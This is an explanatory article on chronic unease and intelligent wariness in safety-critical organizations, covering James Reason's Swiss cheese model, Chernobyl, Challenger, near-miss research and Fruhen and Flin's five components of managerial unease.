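# Chronic unease and intelligent wariness in safety-critical organizations and AI developers

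## What do chronic unease and intelligent wariness mean?

Chronic unease is a lasting concern that risks may not be under control, even when nothing has gone wrong. Its opposite is complacency, or unjustified confidence that the risks are under control. Safety researchers use the term chronic unease for an outlook they found among people who run dangerous technology unusually well, such as air traffic controllers and the crews of nuclear aircraft carriers. The British psychologist James Reason (1938–2025) brought the term into the study of industrial safety in the 1990s. He also used the term intelligent wariness for caution based on safety data and knowledge of the hazards rather than on general fear.

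Reason came to the subject by studying small mistakes. *James Reason*, a memoir for the British Academy by Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues (2026), describes how he had staff and students at Manchester keep diaries of actions that did not go as planned. He wrote about people who spooned cat food into the teapot or tried to open a friend's door with their own key, and he noticed that similar slips occurred in the run-up to disasters. He lacked an account of the organizations in which disasters happen, and took much of it from other people. The sociologist Barry Turner had worked through ten years of British accident inquiries and found that trouble builds up long before the event, at several levels of an organization at once. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, thought accidents in some complex technologies were inevitable and concluded that society should do without those technologies.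 Turner and Reason were more hopeful. If disasters have mundane causes that accumulate, people can look for those causes in advance. Chronic unease is, roughly, the frame of mind of a person who keeps looking for them.

### Organizational accidents and the Swiss cheese model

A roofer's fall from a ladder is an example of what *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) calls an individual accident. The person who made the mistake is often the person hurt, and the harm goes no further. Organizational accidents are much rarer and much worse. They have many causes, at several levels of a company, and can kill people who had nothing to do with the work.

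They are rare because engineers and managers put many layers of defence between a hazard and the people it could harm. Some layers are hardware, such as automatic shutdowns, alarms and containment walls. Others are what Reason calls "paper and people": procedures, drills, training, and the pilot or operator at the controls. A single failure, human or technical, hardly ever gets through all of them.

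Reason pictured the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. He developed the picture partly in conversation with John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, and Pidgeon and colleagues think every senior manager with an interest in safety has probably heard of it. Some holes come from active failures, the errors and rule violations of people at the controls, and these tend to close quickly. Others come from latent conditions, weaknesses left in the system by designers, managers or maintenance staff, which can go unnoticed for years. The holes move, open and close, and an accident happens when holes in every slice briefly line up.

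The 1977 collision of two airliners on the runway at Tenerife, which killed 583 people, is a good case to apply this picture to. The KLM captain made the last error when he began his take-off, wrongly believing he had clearance. But a bomb threat elsewhere had sent many aircraft to an airport too small for them, and the parked planes forced controllers to direct aircraft along unusual routes on the ground. Visibility was poor, and several messages between cockpit and tower had been lost or misunderstood. Blaming only the captain would leave those other conditions in place to contribute to another accident.

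Reason gives a stranger example of a latent condition from the Royal Navy, which had no major war to fight between the 1860s and the 1880s and no more sails to mend. It kept its crews busy with polishing, and captains won promotion by the shine of their ships. Sailors took the armoured watertight doors off their hinges and filed and rubbed them until they gleamed but were no longer watertight. Nobody could have learned of this defect from a ship's accident record until the ship took on water.

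Reason suggests that culture matters so much to systems like these because it can weaken every layer of defence at once. Safety culture is the shared values and beliefs that, together with a company's structures and controls, produce its habits of behaviour. Few things can affect every layer, because the layers are so different. A containment wall and a training course do not usually fail for the same reason, but culture influences both the wall's inspection schedule and the training budget. A simple calculation, which is not Reason's, shows how much a common influence can matter. Suppose a plant has four layers of defence, each of which fails to stop a hazard one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, a hazard gets through all four once in a hundred million times. If a common influence makes each layer three times as likely to fail, the chance of a hazard getting through rises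 81 times (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), to about one in 1.2 million.

Every complex system has holes that nobody knows about, so Reason thinks good and bad cultures differ mainly in what people do about the holes they have found. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office's dealings, but they were not alarmed enough to make it a priority. The treasurer said afterwards that there was no excuse for not making the books balance, but there had always been something more pressing.

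In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason uses airline data to show the importance of culture. He reports that a passenger's risk of being on a flight with a fatal accident in 1995 was about 1 in 260,000 on the worst carriers and 1 in 11 million on the best, a factor of 42, although airlines everywhere fly similar aircraft and train their crews to similar standards. He has "little doubt" that safety culture accounts for most of the gap. He infers this from the similarity in aircraft and training, but airports, regulators, weather and money also differ between countries, and he does not adjust for them.

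### Not forgetting to be afraid

Reason writes that the power of a safety culture comes from "not forgetting to be afraid". He compares miners with control room operators. A miner can see the roof that might fall on him, so most miners stay wary most of the time, even in a badly run mine with poor tools and equipment. Control room operators are far from the process they control and often from the hazard too, and the layers of defence that protect them also make it harder to see what is happening inside the system. Because accidents hardly ever happen, operators can very easily forget to be afraid, as those at Chernobyl did.

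The organizational psychologist Karl Weick called safety a dynamic non-event. Keeping a plant running normally takes constant small adjustments, but people see only the normal operation. They conclude that nothing is happening and that this won't change if they carry on as before.

The accident record cannot correct them when accidents are rare, because it holds too little information. Twenty years without an accident rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only accident rates above roughly one in seven years. A company that averages one disaster every ten years may well have the same clean record as a company that averages one every thousand. *In Search of Safety*, the last chapter of Reason's later book *The Human Contribution* (2008), makes this point without the statistics: two organizations with equally few accidents can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are, and neither will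 know it. Some unsafe organizations avoid accidents by luck, and some have accidents despite doing everything right.

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason argues that when there are no accidents to keep people afraid, the best way, and perhaps the only way, to sustain "intelligent and respectful wariness" is to gather the right kind of data. This requires a system that collects and circulates reports of incidents and near misses, along with regular checks on what he calls the organization's vital signs: maintenance, training, design, procedures, and budgets. Near misses show how small failures might combine, and the checks can be done before anything goes wrong. Reason says that people who run a system have an informed culture when they have up-to-date knowledge of the human, technical, and organizational factors that determine its safety. For his purposes, an informed culture is a safety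 culture.

He builds it out of four others:

- In a reporting culture, people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses.
- In a just culture, they know that managers will punish sabotage or recklessness but not honest error, which by Reason's estimate covers perhaps nine in ten unsafe acts.
- In a flexible culture, control passes in an emergency from those with the highest rank to those who know the task best, and passes back afterwards.
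- A learning culture has the competence to draw the right conclusions from its data and the will to act on them.

They depend closely on each other. The data come from workers, who won't supply them without trust, and that trust is lost if one pilot loses his licence over an honest report. Reason expects organizations to fail most often at acting on the data, and he admits that a book can do little to give top managers the will to act.

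Reason's evidence on whether more reporting improves safety is mixed. At British Airways, the number of safety reports that crews filed more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while the number that analysts rated as severe or high risk fell by two-thirds from early 1993 to early 1995. This is encouraging, though the airline was assessing itself and there was no comparison group. In a Swedish study, which dealt mostly with individual accidents, a new incident-reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from workers, but accidents did not fall significantly. In a follow-up, researchers also trained people to recognize a critical incident, and injuries became 56 per cent less severe, but accidents were as frequent as before. Reason concludes that people need to know what counts as an incident. Another lesson could be that reports do not reduce accidents by themselves, as one would expect from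 his remarks on the will to act.

### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary grew out of research on high-reliability organizations, which do hazardous work with far fewer serious accidents than their conditions would suggest. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts dates the start of this research to the mid-1980s at Berkeley, where she worked with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, soon joined by Weick. The group observed work on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a Californian nuclear power plant.

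In 1987, Weick wrote that reliability takes "a chronic suspicion that small deviations may enlarge". He was discussing the structural failures that brought down the Alexander Kielland, a Norwegian rig. Flin quotes the passage in her short history of the idea in *Enhancing Safety Performance* (2018) and credits Reason with introducing the term "chronic unease" ten years after Weick. Reason uses it to sum up field notes by La Porte and Paula Consolini, who had found an "ever-present cloud over operations" in the organizations they studied. People there knew almost everything technical about their work but still feared "being lulled" into thinking they had prepared for every contingency. Reason says that such organizations suffer chronic unease, and in the next sentence he calls the same attitude intelligent wariness. He seems to mean the same thing by both terms, although the first describes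 how the attitude feels and the second describes what makes it useful.

Reason had described chronic unease as something organizations suffered from, but in 1999 Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden, treated it as a mark of the most advanced safety cultures. Hudson described safety culture as a series of stages, ending with the "generative" stage, where people are well informed and trust one another. Ellis, in *Weick's understanding of mindfulness*, quotes him as saying that organizations at this stage lack complacency even when accidents are scarce, and that this "has been labelled chronic unease". However, a company that places itself at this stage has a reason to relax, and Reason had already warned that anyone convinced their organization has a good safety culture is almost certainly mistaken.

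Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld published their own account in the same year. They described five habits of high-reliability organizations, which they together called collective mindfulness: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to expertise. Preoccupation with failure, the habit closest to chronic unease, means treating small faults as signs of possible larger ones, and so wanting to hear about them. Ellis retells their example of a seaman on the carrier USS Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. His officers sent every aircraft in the air to land on shore, at great trouble and no doubt expense, and then commended him at a formal ceremony. According to *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of this research, people in such systems "assume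 that each day will be a bad day", which is hard to keep up.

Later writers added their own terms. In 2008 Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, wrote of the "restless mind", which is aware that things can go wrong and alert to weak signals, the ambiguous signs of trouble that are easy to explain away. Reason later put more emphasis on chronic unease. In *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, another chapter of *The Human Contribution*, he calls it the defining characteristic of high-reliability organizations, if they have only one, and offers the grey squirrels outside his window as a model of it. Research lagged behind this discussion. When Flin and her colleagues searched the literature for a study published in 2014, they found only nine articles that described chronic unease, and from these they drew five psychological components.

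The Berkeley studies, and everything built on them, are also limited because the researchers chose organizations that already had excellent records and then described the people in them. To know whether unease made the difference, researchers would also need to study organizations with poor records and see whether people there were less uneasy. Reason briefly notes that discipline and long training may explain much of the success, since the organizations were military or had many ex-military staff in key positions.

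### What "intelligent" adds

Fear is not enough, and can make things worse. Reason describes organizations that find a way to lower their collective anxiety and then repeat it whether or not it works. After an incident they write another procedure, or blame someone and send him for retraining, but the latent condition remains. Wariness is intelligent when people know which hazards could get through which defences and have fresh information about the state of those defences. *In Search of Safety* adds a test that fear alone would not pass. Wary managers treat a long quiet spell as a time of heightened danger and go over their defences again, rather than concluding that the plant is safe enough. Taken literally, the claim that danger is heightened is too strong, since quiet years are, if anything, weak evidence that a system is safe. On Reason's account, they are dangerous because managers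 respond to them by moving money and attention back to production.

Wariness also differs from pessimism, though Flin's group counts pessimism among the ingredients of chronic unease. The carrier crews expected trouble and launched their aircraft anyway. Weick thought that organizations should swap stories of past errors partly because people become more confident when they learn that others got into the same trouble and got out of it. A complete pessimist would expect the recovery to fail too. Still, unease is in tension with a definition of safety culture by Britain's Health and Safety Commission, with which Reason says he is in sympathy. It lists "confidence in the efficacy of preventive measures" among the signs of a good safety culture. Confidence and unease are compatible only if they are about different things. For example, someone can trust a relief valve to do what it was built for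 and still doubt that its designers thought of everything.

Wariness is suspicion about the state of the system, not distrust of one's colleagues. It includes recognizing that any competent person, oneself included, is likely to make a mistake sooner or later. Crew members on the carriers monitored one another closely, and La Porte and Consolini were struck that they did so without losing trust or confidence. If people took each check as an accusation, they would stop reporting their errors, and wariness depends on those reports.

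Wariness is easy to confuse with rule-following, since high-reliability organizations have many rules and train hard in them. On a routine day, their staff decide little beyond which procedure to apply. But they also look for flaws in the procedures and propose changes. When the wind shifts over a busy airport, the controllers gather round the screens, trade advice and let the most experienced among them lead, because two aircraft coming too close is, as La Porte and Consolini put it, "too awful to trust to rules alone". Unease concerns the situations that the people who wrote the rules could not foresee.

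### Does unease belong to persons or to organizations?

Social scientists disagree about whether culture is something an organization has, meaning practices and controls that managers can change, or something it is, meaning the beliefs and values of everyone in it. Reason takes the first view. He relies on the anthropologist Geert Hofstede, who concluded from his research that adults' values can rarely, if ever, be changed according to a plan, while structures and practices respond fairly predictably. The advice is therefore to start with practices, by setting up the reporting system, fixing the rules on blame, and putting safety on the board's agenda. Beliefs are supposed to follow, because acting and doing, Reason says, "can lead to thinking and believing". He cites no research for this last claim in 1997 or 1998, and by the end of the 1997 chapter he grants that a company can have all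 the right components and still not have a safety culture.

It is unclear who is supposed to be uneasy. Reason writes of organizations that suffer chronic unease, but an organization has no feelings, and the notes he quotes are about what people in it feared. An organization can, however, have practices that continue whoever is in charge. *In Search of Safety* calls for a "CEO-proof" culture, because chief executives change jobs often and a new one may not share the old one's worries.

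By the time of *The Human Contribution*, Reason thought both were necessary. To show what happens with only one, the book's *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* reports a study in which Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals deal with missing supplies, broken equipment and wrong information. The nurses were alert and resourceful, and 93 per cent of the time they found a quick local fix and went on caring for the patient. When they asked for help, they tended to ask another nurse rather than someone senior enough to remove the cause, so the managers never learned of the problem and it came back. Reason's imaginary technical manager is the opposite case. He has an incident-reporting system, a fair disciplinary procedure and several expensive improvements, and has perhaps stopped worrying because of them. Reason would ask him how many levels of management separate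 the person who analyses safety data from the chief executive, and whether a safety post is a good career move or a place to put people who are past their best.

Whether unease belongs to people or to organizations affects how a researcher would assess a company's wariness. A researcher who thinks it belongs to people will interview the managers, which is close to what Flin and her colleagues set out to do at an oil company. One who thinks it belongs to organizations will read the board's agendas and count the reporting levels, and could easily reach a different conclusion about the same company.

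## Why does wariness fade when nothing goes wrong?

Whether unease belongs to people or to organizations, it tends to fade in years without accidents, even when everyone is diligent and honest. It starts to fade because the daily work of preventing accidents produces nothing that anyone can see or count, which is what Weick meant by a dynamic non-event.

Suppose the maintenance crew at a chemical plant replaces a pump seal every six months, and the seal has never leaked. A manager who needs to cut costs asks whether every nine months would be enough. The crew tries it, the seal holds, and the saving appears in the next quarter's accounts. A year later the manager proposes twelve months. The seal may now be much more likely to leak, but nobody has seen any difference. Even a leak would probably do no harm, because the plant also has a gas detector and an automatic shutdown. But someone else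 may have made a saving on the gas detector that looked just as sensible.

Decisions like these look reasonable because the benefit is immediate, while the drawback is a slightly higher chance of something that has never happened. Reason points out that no organization is in business only to be safe. Managers have to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable and also keep the company solvent. He cites Hudson's rough figures for oil exploration, in which a company that takes very little risk might earn 8 per cent or less on its investment, hardly more than a bank would pay. Moderate risk might earn 12 per cent, and high risk might earn 15 per cent but leave very little margin before the risk becomes unacceptable. A company with no recent accidents has an obvious reason to take more risk for a higher return.

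The layers of defence make this drift hard to notice. When one layer fails, the others compensate, and nobody understands the whole system well enough to see that several have weakened at once. The anthropologist Constance Perin called this "the case of the unrocked boat". She was writing about the largely uneventful years before the 1988 rail crash at Clapham Junction in London, when safeguards gradually eroded. Reason thinks the phrase fits many other disasters, including the explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform and the fire at King's Cross Underground station.

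A disaster can interrupt this process. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason writes that a bad accident can convert people to the "safety faith", but that such conversions are all too often short-lived.

### How much ten quiet years are worth

A quiet period is some evidence of safety. If one plant has a 1 per cent chance of a major accident each year, and another that looks the same from outside has a 5 per cent chance, the probability of ten years without a major accident is about 0.90 (0.99¹⁰) at the first and 0.60 (0.95¹⁰) at the second. Ten quiet years are therefore only 1.5 times as likely at the safer plant. An observer who initially thought she was equally likely to be looking at either plant should, after ten quiet years, be 60 per cent confident that it is the safer one.

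| Years without an accident | Probability at 1% a year | Probability at 5% a year | Factor in favour of the safer plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.006 | 62 |

An accident in any given year is five times as likely at the dangerous plant, so one accident cancels the evidence from about 39 quiet years. But ten years is a large part of a career, and someone who has worked that long at a plant without an accident will probably feel much more than 60 per cent sure that it is safe.

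Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has not yet harmed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of the "rule of three". If none of n patients has had a complication, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, as long as n is more than 30. The 3 comes from asking how high the risk p could be before a clean record became a one-in-twenty piece of luck. That means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, p comes out near 3/n. After 300 operations without a death, a death rate of about 1 per cent is still compatible with the record. The rule comes from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, which they called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

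### What people attend to instead

Reason's historical cases suggest that when danger is out of sight, people turn their attention to what they can still see and measure. Victorian navy captains had few chances in peacetime to show what their gunners could do, but anyone could see whether a ship sparkled. Some captains spent large sums of their own money on paint and polish, and sailors worked so hard at polishing the watertight doors that they ruined them. Reason treats this as an adaptation that went wrong, because the navy became excellent at something that made its ships more likely to sink.

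People can nearly always put off investigating a discrepancy that has not yet caused harm. Managers at Barings saw the warning, but the treasurer's later explanation suggests they ranked the missing money below other business.

Chernobyl is a more extreme case. In April 1986, the station's managers planned to test whether a turbine still spinning after a power failure could drive the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. They hoped the result would make the reactor safer. In earlier tests they had left the safety systems on and kept the reactor stable, but had failed to get a sustained current. This time they planned to switch off the emergency core cooling. One plant manager later told the chief investigator that a nuclear power station was only a big samovar. During the night an operator's error let the reactor's power fall dangerously low. The crew carried on, disabling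 one safety system after another hoping to complete the test, and recognized the danger only in the last minute.

Reason says these operators "had never learned to be afraid", so it would be wrong to say they had forgotten to be. The Soviet authorities had concealed nuclear accidents even from people in the industry. Medvedev, a Soviet nuclear engineer whom Reason quotes, wrote that for 35 years people at nuclear stations did not tell each other about accidents. The crew believed their industry had a nearly perfect record. They had also just won an award for delivering the most electricity to the grid, and they had almost the same status in Soviet society as cosmonauts.

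Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, though, because other Soviet stations had turned down the same test as too risky. Reason's account also relies on early reports that mostly blamed the operators. In 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised their report and gave more weight to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly speed up the reaction as they went in. Nobody had properly explained this flaw to the operators, which helps explain why they had not learned to fear it.

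### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the explanation that managers understood the danger and gambled in order to keep to the schedule, although she had begun her research expecting to find misconduct of this kind.

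In Vaughan's account, the designers expected that hot gas would never damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into one of them. They worked out how much of a ring could burn away before it stopped sealing. Because the damage was well within that limit and there was a second ring in case the first failed, they classed the problem as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again. When later flights came back with damaged rings, the engineers compared the new damage with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design. In 1985, gas got past a first ring and reached the second, and they found reasons to accept that too.

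Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which departures from a safety standard come to seem acceptable because no harm has followed. The engineers she studied followed NASA's procedures, held formal reviews before each launch and wrote down their reasons, so they did not think they were cutting corners or breaking rules. The warnings reached them mixed with reassuring results and after a while became routine. Vaughan thought two features of the organization contributed. People were so used to the pressure to launch that they had stopped noticing it, and information about the joint was so scattered among offices and documents that few people saw the joint's full history.

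The evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol argued against flying because the weather was unusually cold and rubber rings seal poorly when cold. NASA managers replied that the evidence was inconclusive, since rings had also been damaged on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The discussion had focused on the flights with damage. A presidential commission later included the undamaged flights and found that rings had been damaged on every cold launch but only a few warm ones.

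Some people were still worried. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, had warned his managers in a memo the previous summer that the joint could cost lives. But after 24 successful flights, engineers who would once have had to show that the shuttle was safe to launch now had to show that it was unsafe.

Twenty-four successful flights were too few to show that the shuttle was that safe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, 24 successes in a row had a probability of 79 per cent, and if the managers were right, almost 100 per cent. The record was therefore less than 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers', although the two figures differed by a factor of a thousand. NASA lost a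 second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on many earlier flights without disaster. By the end of the programme, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

Vaughan's explanation shares a weakness with most studies of disasters. The history of a failed project will include problems that engineers examined and accepted, but engineers on successful projects accept problems too, because they could hardly build anything otherwise. To find out whether a lucky escape makes people bolder, researchers need to compare people who have had one with similar people who have not.

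### Do lucky escapes make people bolder?

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have run experiments of this kind since the 2000s, focusing on near misses. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) describes near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance. In a first study, *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. Because only luck separates a near miss from a failure, the difference between those two ratings largely reflected luck.

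In their second set of studies, participants made the decisions themselves in a simulation, operating a planetary rover day by day and risking damage to its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley paid student participants according to a payoff scale. In one of these experiments, everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a final paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often and felt the situation was less dangerous.

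Dillon and Tinsley found that these participants felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This did not fit well with the explanation that they were sensibly updating their estimates, as the two-plant calculation recommends. Such updating could be reasonable, since a rover that has survived a hazard may really be tougher than an untried one. The researchers speculate that the feeling of risk comes from quick associations, while the estimate comes from following rules. If they are right, a manager could write the correct accident probability in a report and still take chances she would have refused before the lucky escape.

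*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) also reports that, in hurricane and flood studies, people who knew of earlier near misses took fewer precautions. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, this was true of both professional risk experts and the public. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) describes a later experiment in which one group got no information about past hurricanes, another read about a near miss with no bad consequences, and a third read about one with obvious bad consequences. Only the harmless near miss made people less likely to protect themselves. Participants' general willingness to take risks was the same in all three groups, but those who had read about the harmless near miss were more optimistic, which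 helped to explain their choices.

How people interpret a near miss therefore matters a great deal. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people take as a sign that the system can cope, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. The same event can be interpreted either way. After shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, engineers could truthfully have said that the second O-ring had saved the mission or that the first had failed.

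AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, from an American association of workplace health specialists, calls the evidence that people find near misses reassuring "unequivocal". This is too strong, because most of the evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios, and studies of real events give a more mixed picture. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, telephoned 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida in 2019 while a hurricane was heading towards them. The hurricane missed, and the 255 people they resurveyed some months later were less worried about flooding than before. However, people have good reason to worry more about floods when a hurricane is approaching, and the study had no comparison group that had not been threatened. Dillon also mentions an earlier study of South Carolina, where evacuating in 1996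 for a hurricane that went elsewhere had only a minor effect on whether people evacuated for the next one.

The best evidence that organizations can learn from near misses comes from airlines. According to Georgetown University, Peter Madsen and his colleagues used data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognized category that had already caused accidents. The airlines may have been missing the lessons of other near misses. If this holds elsewhere, organizations learn least from near misses that involve a kind of accident they have never had.

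### When a clean record is good evidence

Some statisticians think people are often too pessimistic about records with no accidents. The rule of three gives the highest risk still compatible with the data, which can be far above the most likely one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that this pessimism compounds when people combine several risks. Suppose a machine has run 300 times and none of its four parts has failed. The rule gives a maximum failure rate of 1 per cent for each part, which adds up to 4 per cent for the machine. But the whole machine has also run 300 times without a failure, so applying the rule to it directly gives 1 per cent.

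Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and to use everything one knows, including what one knew before the record began. Pretending to know nothing does not work well, because different ways of doing it give different answers. After ten years without an accident, one standard way of representing ignorance gives an expected accident risk of 8 per cent a year, and another gives 4.5 per cent. An engineer who has tested a plant's components and studied similar plants can estimate the risk much better than either method. This is a good argument, but it makes the accident-free years less important, since most of her confidence would come from the tests and the other plants.

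A clean record is strong evidence of safety when it includes enough trials that an accident would probably have happened if the risk were too high. Reason puts the fatal accident rate for commercial aviation in the 1990s at about one per million departures. By the rule of three, an airline needs three million departures without a fatal accident to show that its rate is no higher than that. An airline with 1,000 departures a day would reach that number in a little over eight years, while one with 50 a day would need more than 160. The whole industry has enough flights to measure its accident rate quite precisely, but a single nuclear plant, or a new technology with a few years of use, has too short a record to do the same.

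The past trials must also resemble the next one. The two dozen shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster had all launched in warmer weather, so they were a poor guide to a launch in freezing weather. And someone must have recorded any accidents. The Soviet nuclear industry had a clean record partly because nobody was allowed to record its accidents.

Even a long, honest safety record from stable conditions shows only how safe a plant is while its people remain wary. If they have been checking valves and reporting their mistakes for thirty years, they can reasonably conclude from a good record that these precautions are working. But if they conclude that the plant is safe and cut back on the checks, they change one of the conditions that produced the record, which makes it a much poorer guide to the years that follow.

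## What is chronic unease made of, and how much is too much?

Some managers stay wary through long quiet periods. In the 2010s the industrial psychologists Rhona Flin and Laura Fruhen tried to work out what such managers have in common. Their sponsor, a multinational oil and gas company, had already produced safety materials urging its operational staff to keep a respectful unease about the risks around them. Flin says the researchers wanted to know how senior managers experience chronic unease, how it affects their behaviour, and whether they think it helps safety and the business.

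Writers on high-reliability organizations often used the term "chronic unease", but hardly anyone had defined it well enough to measure it. In *Chronic unease for safety in managers*, Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014) sorted the descriptions in the nine articles they could find by theme and arrived at five components: pessimism, propensity to worry, vigilance, requisite imagination and flexible thinking. They called this a "preliminary conceptualisation", which seems right, because nine articles can show how safety researchers use the term but not how wary managers think.

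### Five components in one decision

*How to Manage Risks with Chronic Unease*, by Fruhen, gives an example that helps show the components of chronic unease. An air traffic supervisor's staff tell her that yesterday they broke the record for arrivals in one hour. She could congratulate them, or she could wonder how much pressure the record put on the controllers. Suppose, going beyond Fruhen's article, that the airport now wants to schedule that many arrivals every summer morning, and the supervisor has to decide whether to agree.

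- Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention over long periods and to stay alert to signals. The supervisor notices that pilots broke off more landings than usual during the record hour, although nobody mentioned it to her.
- Pessimism is a disposition to expect failures and other bad events. Flin treats it as an attitude to the future and not as an emotion. The supervisor assumes that if the airport runs at this rate every morning, one of those mornings will go badly.
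- Propensity to worry is a tendency to react emotionally to the possibility of failure. It can be a lasting trait or a passing state. The supervisor is still thinking about the record hour when she is trying to fall asleep.
- Requisite imagination is "the fine art of anticipating what might go wrong", in a definition that Flin takes from Adamski and Westrum. The supervisor pictures a full morning on which fog arrives before the forecast said it would. A dozen aircraft need somewhere to wait, and two of them are short of fuel.
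- Flexible thinking means looking at a problem from several angles and questioning one's assumptions. The supervisor asks how the controllers managed so many arrivals. They may have been skilful, or lucky with the wind, or competing with another shift. She then looks for an answer other than yes or no, and agrees to the higher rate in clear weather with a spare controller on duty.

In *‘Chronic unease’ for safety in senior managers*, Fruhen and Flin (2016) classify pessimism and propensity to worry as traits and the other three components as cognitive abilities. A person could have the abilities without the traits. The supervisor might have noticed the broken-off landings, imagined the fog and made the same decision without worrying, so it isn't obvious why a company should want its managers to be uneasy as well as attentive and imaginative.

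Fruhen argues that a gut feeling is additional, though highly subjective, information that managers can use to decide where to look when the facts are unclear. In *Managing Safety*, Flin and Fruhen (2015) make the related argument that managers rarely have complete data about what is happening in their organizations, and that "requisite anxiety" together with problem-solving skills can help them make the best use of the data they have. For example, a record number of arrivals is good news by the airport's usual measure, so someone who feels fine about it has no particular reason to look for problems.

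That is plausible, but people in the industry do not necessarily think of worry when asked what makes a leader good for safety. In earlier research that the University of Aberdeen summarizes, Fruhen, Flin and two colleagues used a short questionnaire to ask 76 people who reported directly to the chief executives of European air traffic organizations which characteristics and behaviours were ideal for a chief executive's influence on safety. They also interviewed nine senior managers about their daily work on safety. Social competence and knowledge of safety stood out most in the answers, followed by motivation, problem-solving, personality and interpersonal leadership skills. Unease is not named, although "personality" could cover it. It may be missing because the questionnaire was about influencing other people, for which a worried manner might not help, and not about noticing trouble.

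### What 27 managers said

For the 2016 study, Fruhen and Flin interviewed 27 senior managers from several energy companies about how they led on safety. The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewer had set topics but could follow up on answers. The researchers searched the transcripts for the five components and found all of them. Flexible thinking came up most often, followed by pessimism, propensity to worry, vigilance and requisite imagination. The managers also talked about experience, which was not one of the five.

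The components are ordered by how often they came up, which may have little to do with how much each one matters. Most managers would rather describe themselves as flexible thinkers than as worriers, but that can't fully explain the order, because pessimism came second and few people would present it to a researcher as a strength.

Fruhen writes that intuition about safety often comes from experience. The kind of experience matters, because a manager who has lived through an explosion knows something she would not have learned in thirty uneventful years.

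When the researchers marked a passage as flexible thinking, they often marked it as a behaviour too. They concluded that flexible thinking is partly a response to unease, and that other people can observe it. Fruhen's article for the aviation industry puts the components in a sequence. Vigilance and experience affect whether a manager notices signs of risk. Imagination, pessimism and the propensity to worry affect how uneasy she then feels. In this sequence, she responds to that unease with flexible thinking, and experience replaces flexible thinking as one of the five characteristics that make a manager uneasy.

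Anyone who wants to measure chronic unease needs to settle this. Suppose a questionnaire counted flexible thinking as part of unease. Managers who are good at solving safety problems would then score as uneasy partly because of that skill. Researchers using it would probably find that uneasy managers handle safety better, even if the feeling of unease contributed nothing.

Unease also went with seeking information, showing commitment to safety, and two styles of leadership. Transformational leaders inspire people to work for a shared purpose, while transactional leaders set clear goals and reward those who meet them. Fruhen advises managers that unease does nothing by itself, and may make them less effective unless they turn it into such actions.

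The managers thought that chronic unease was good for safety but bad for business and for themselves personally. They described both good and bad effects on how their teams got on. If they are right, the harm that worrying does to a person's own life, and perhaps to her results, is one more reason for wariness to fade.

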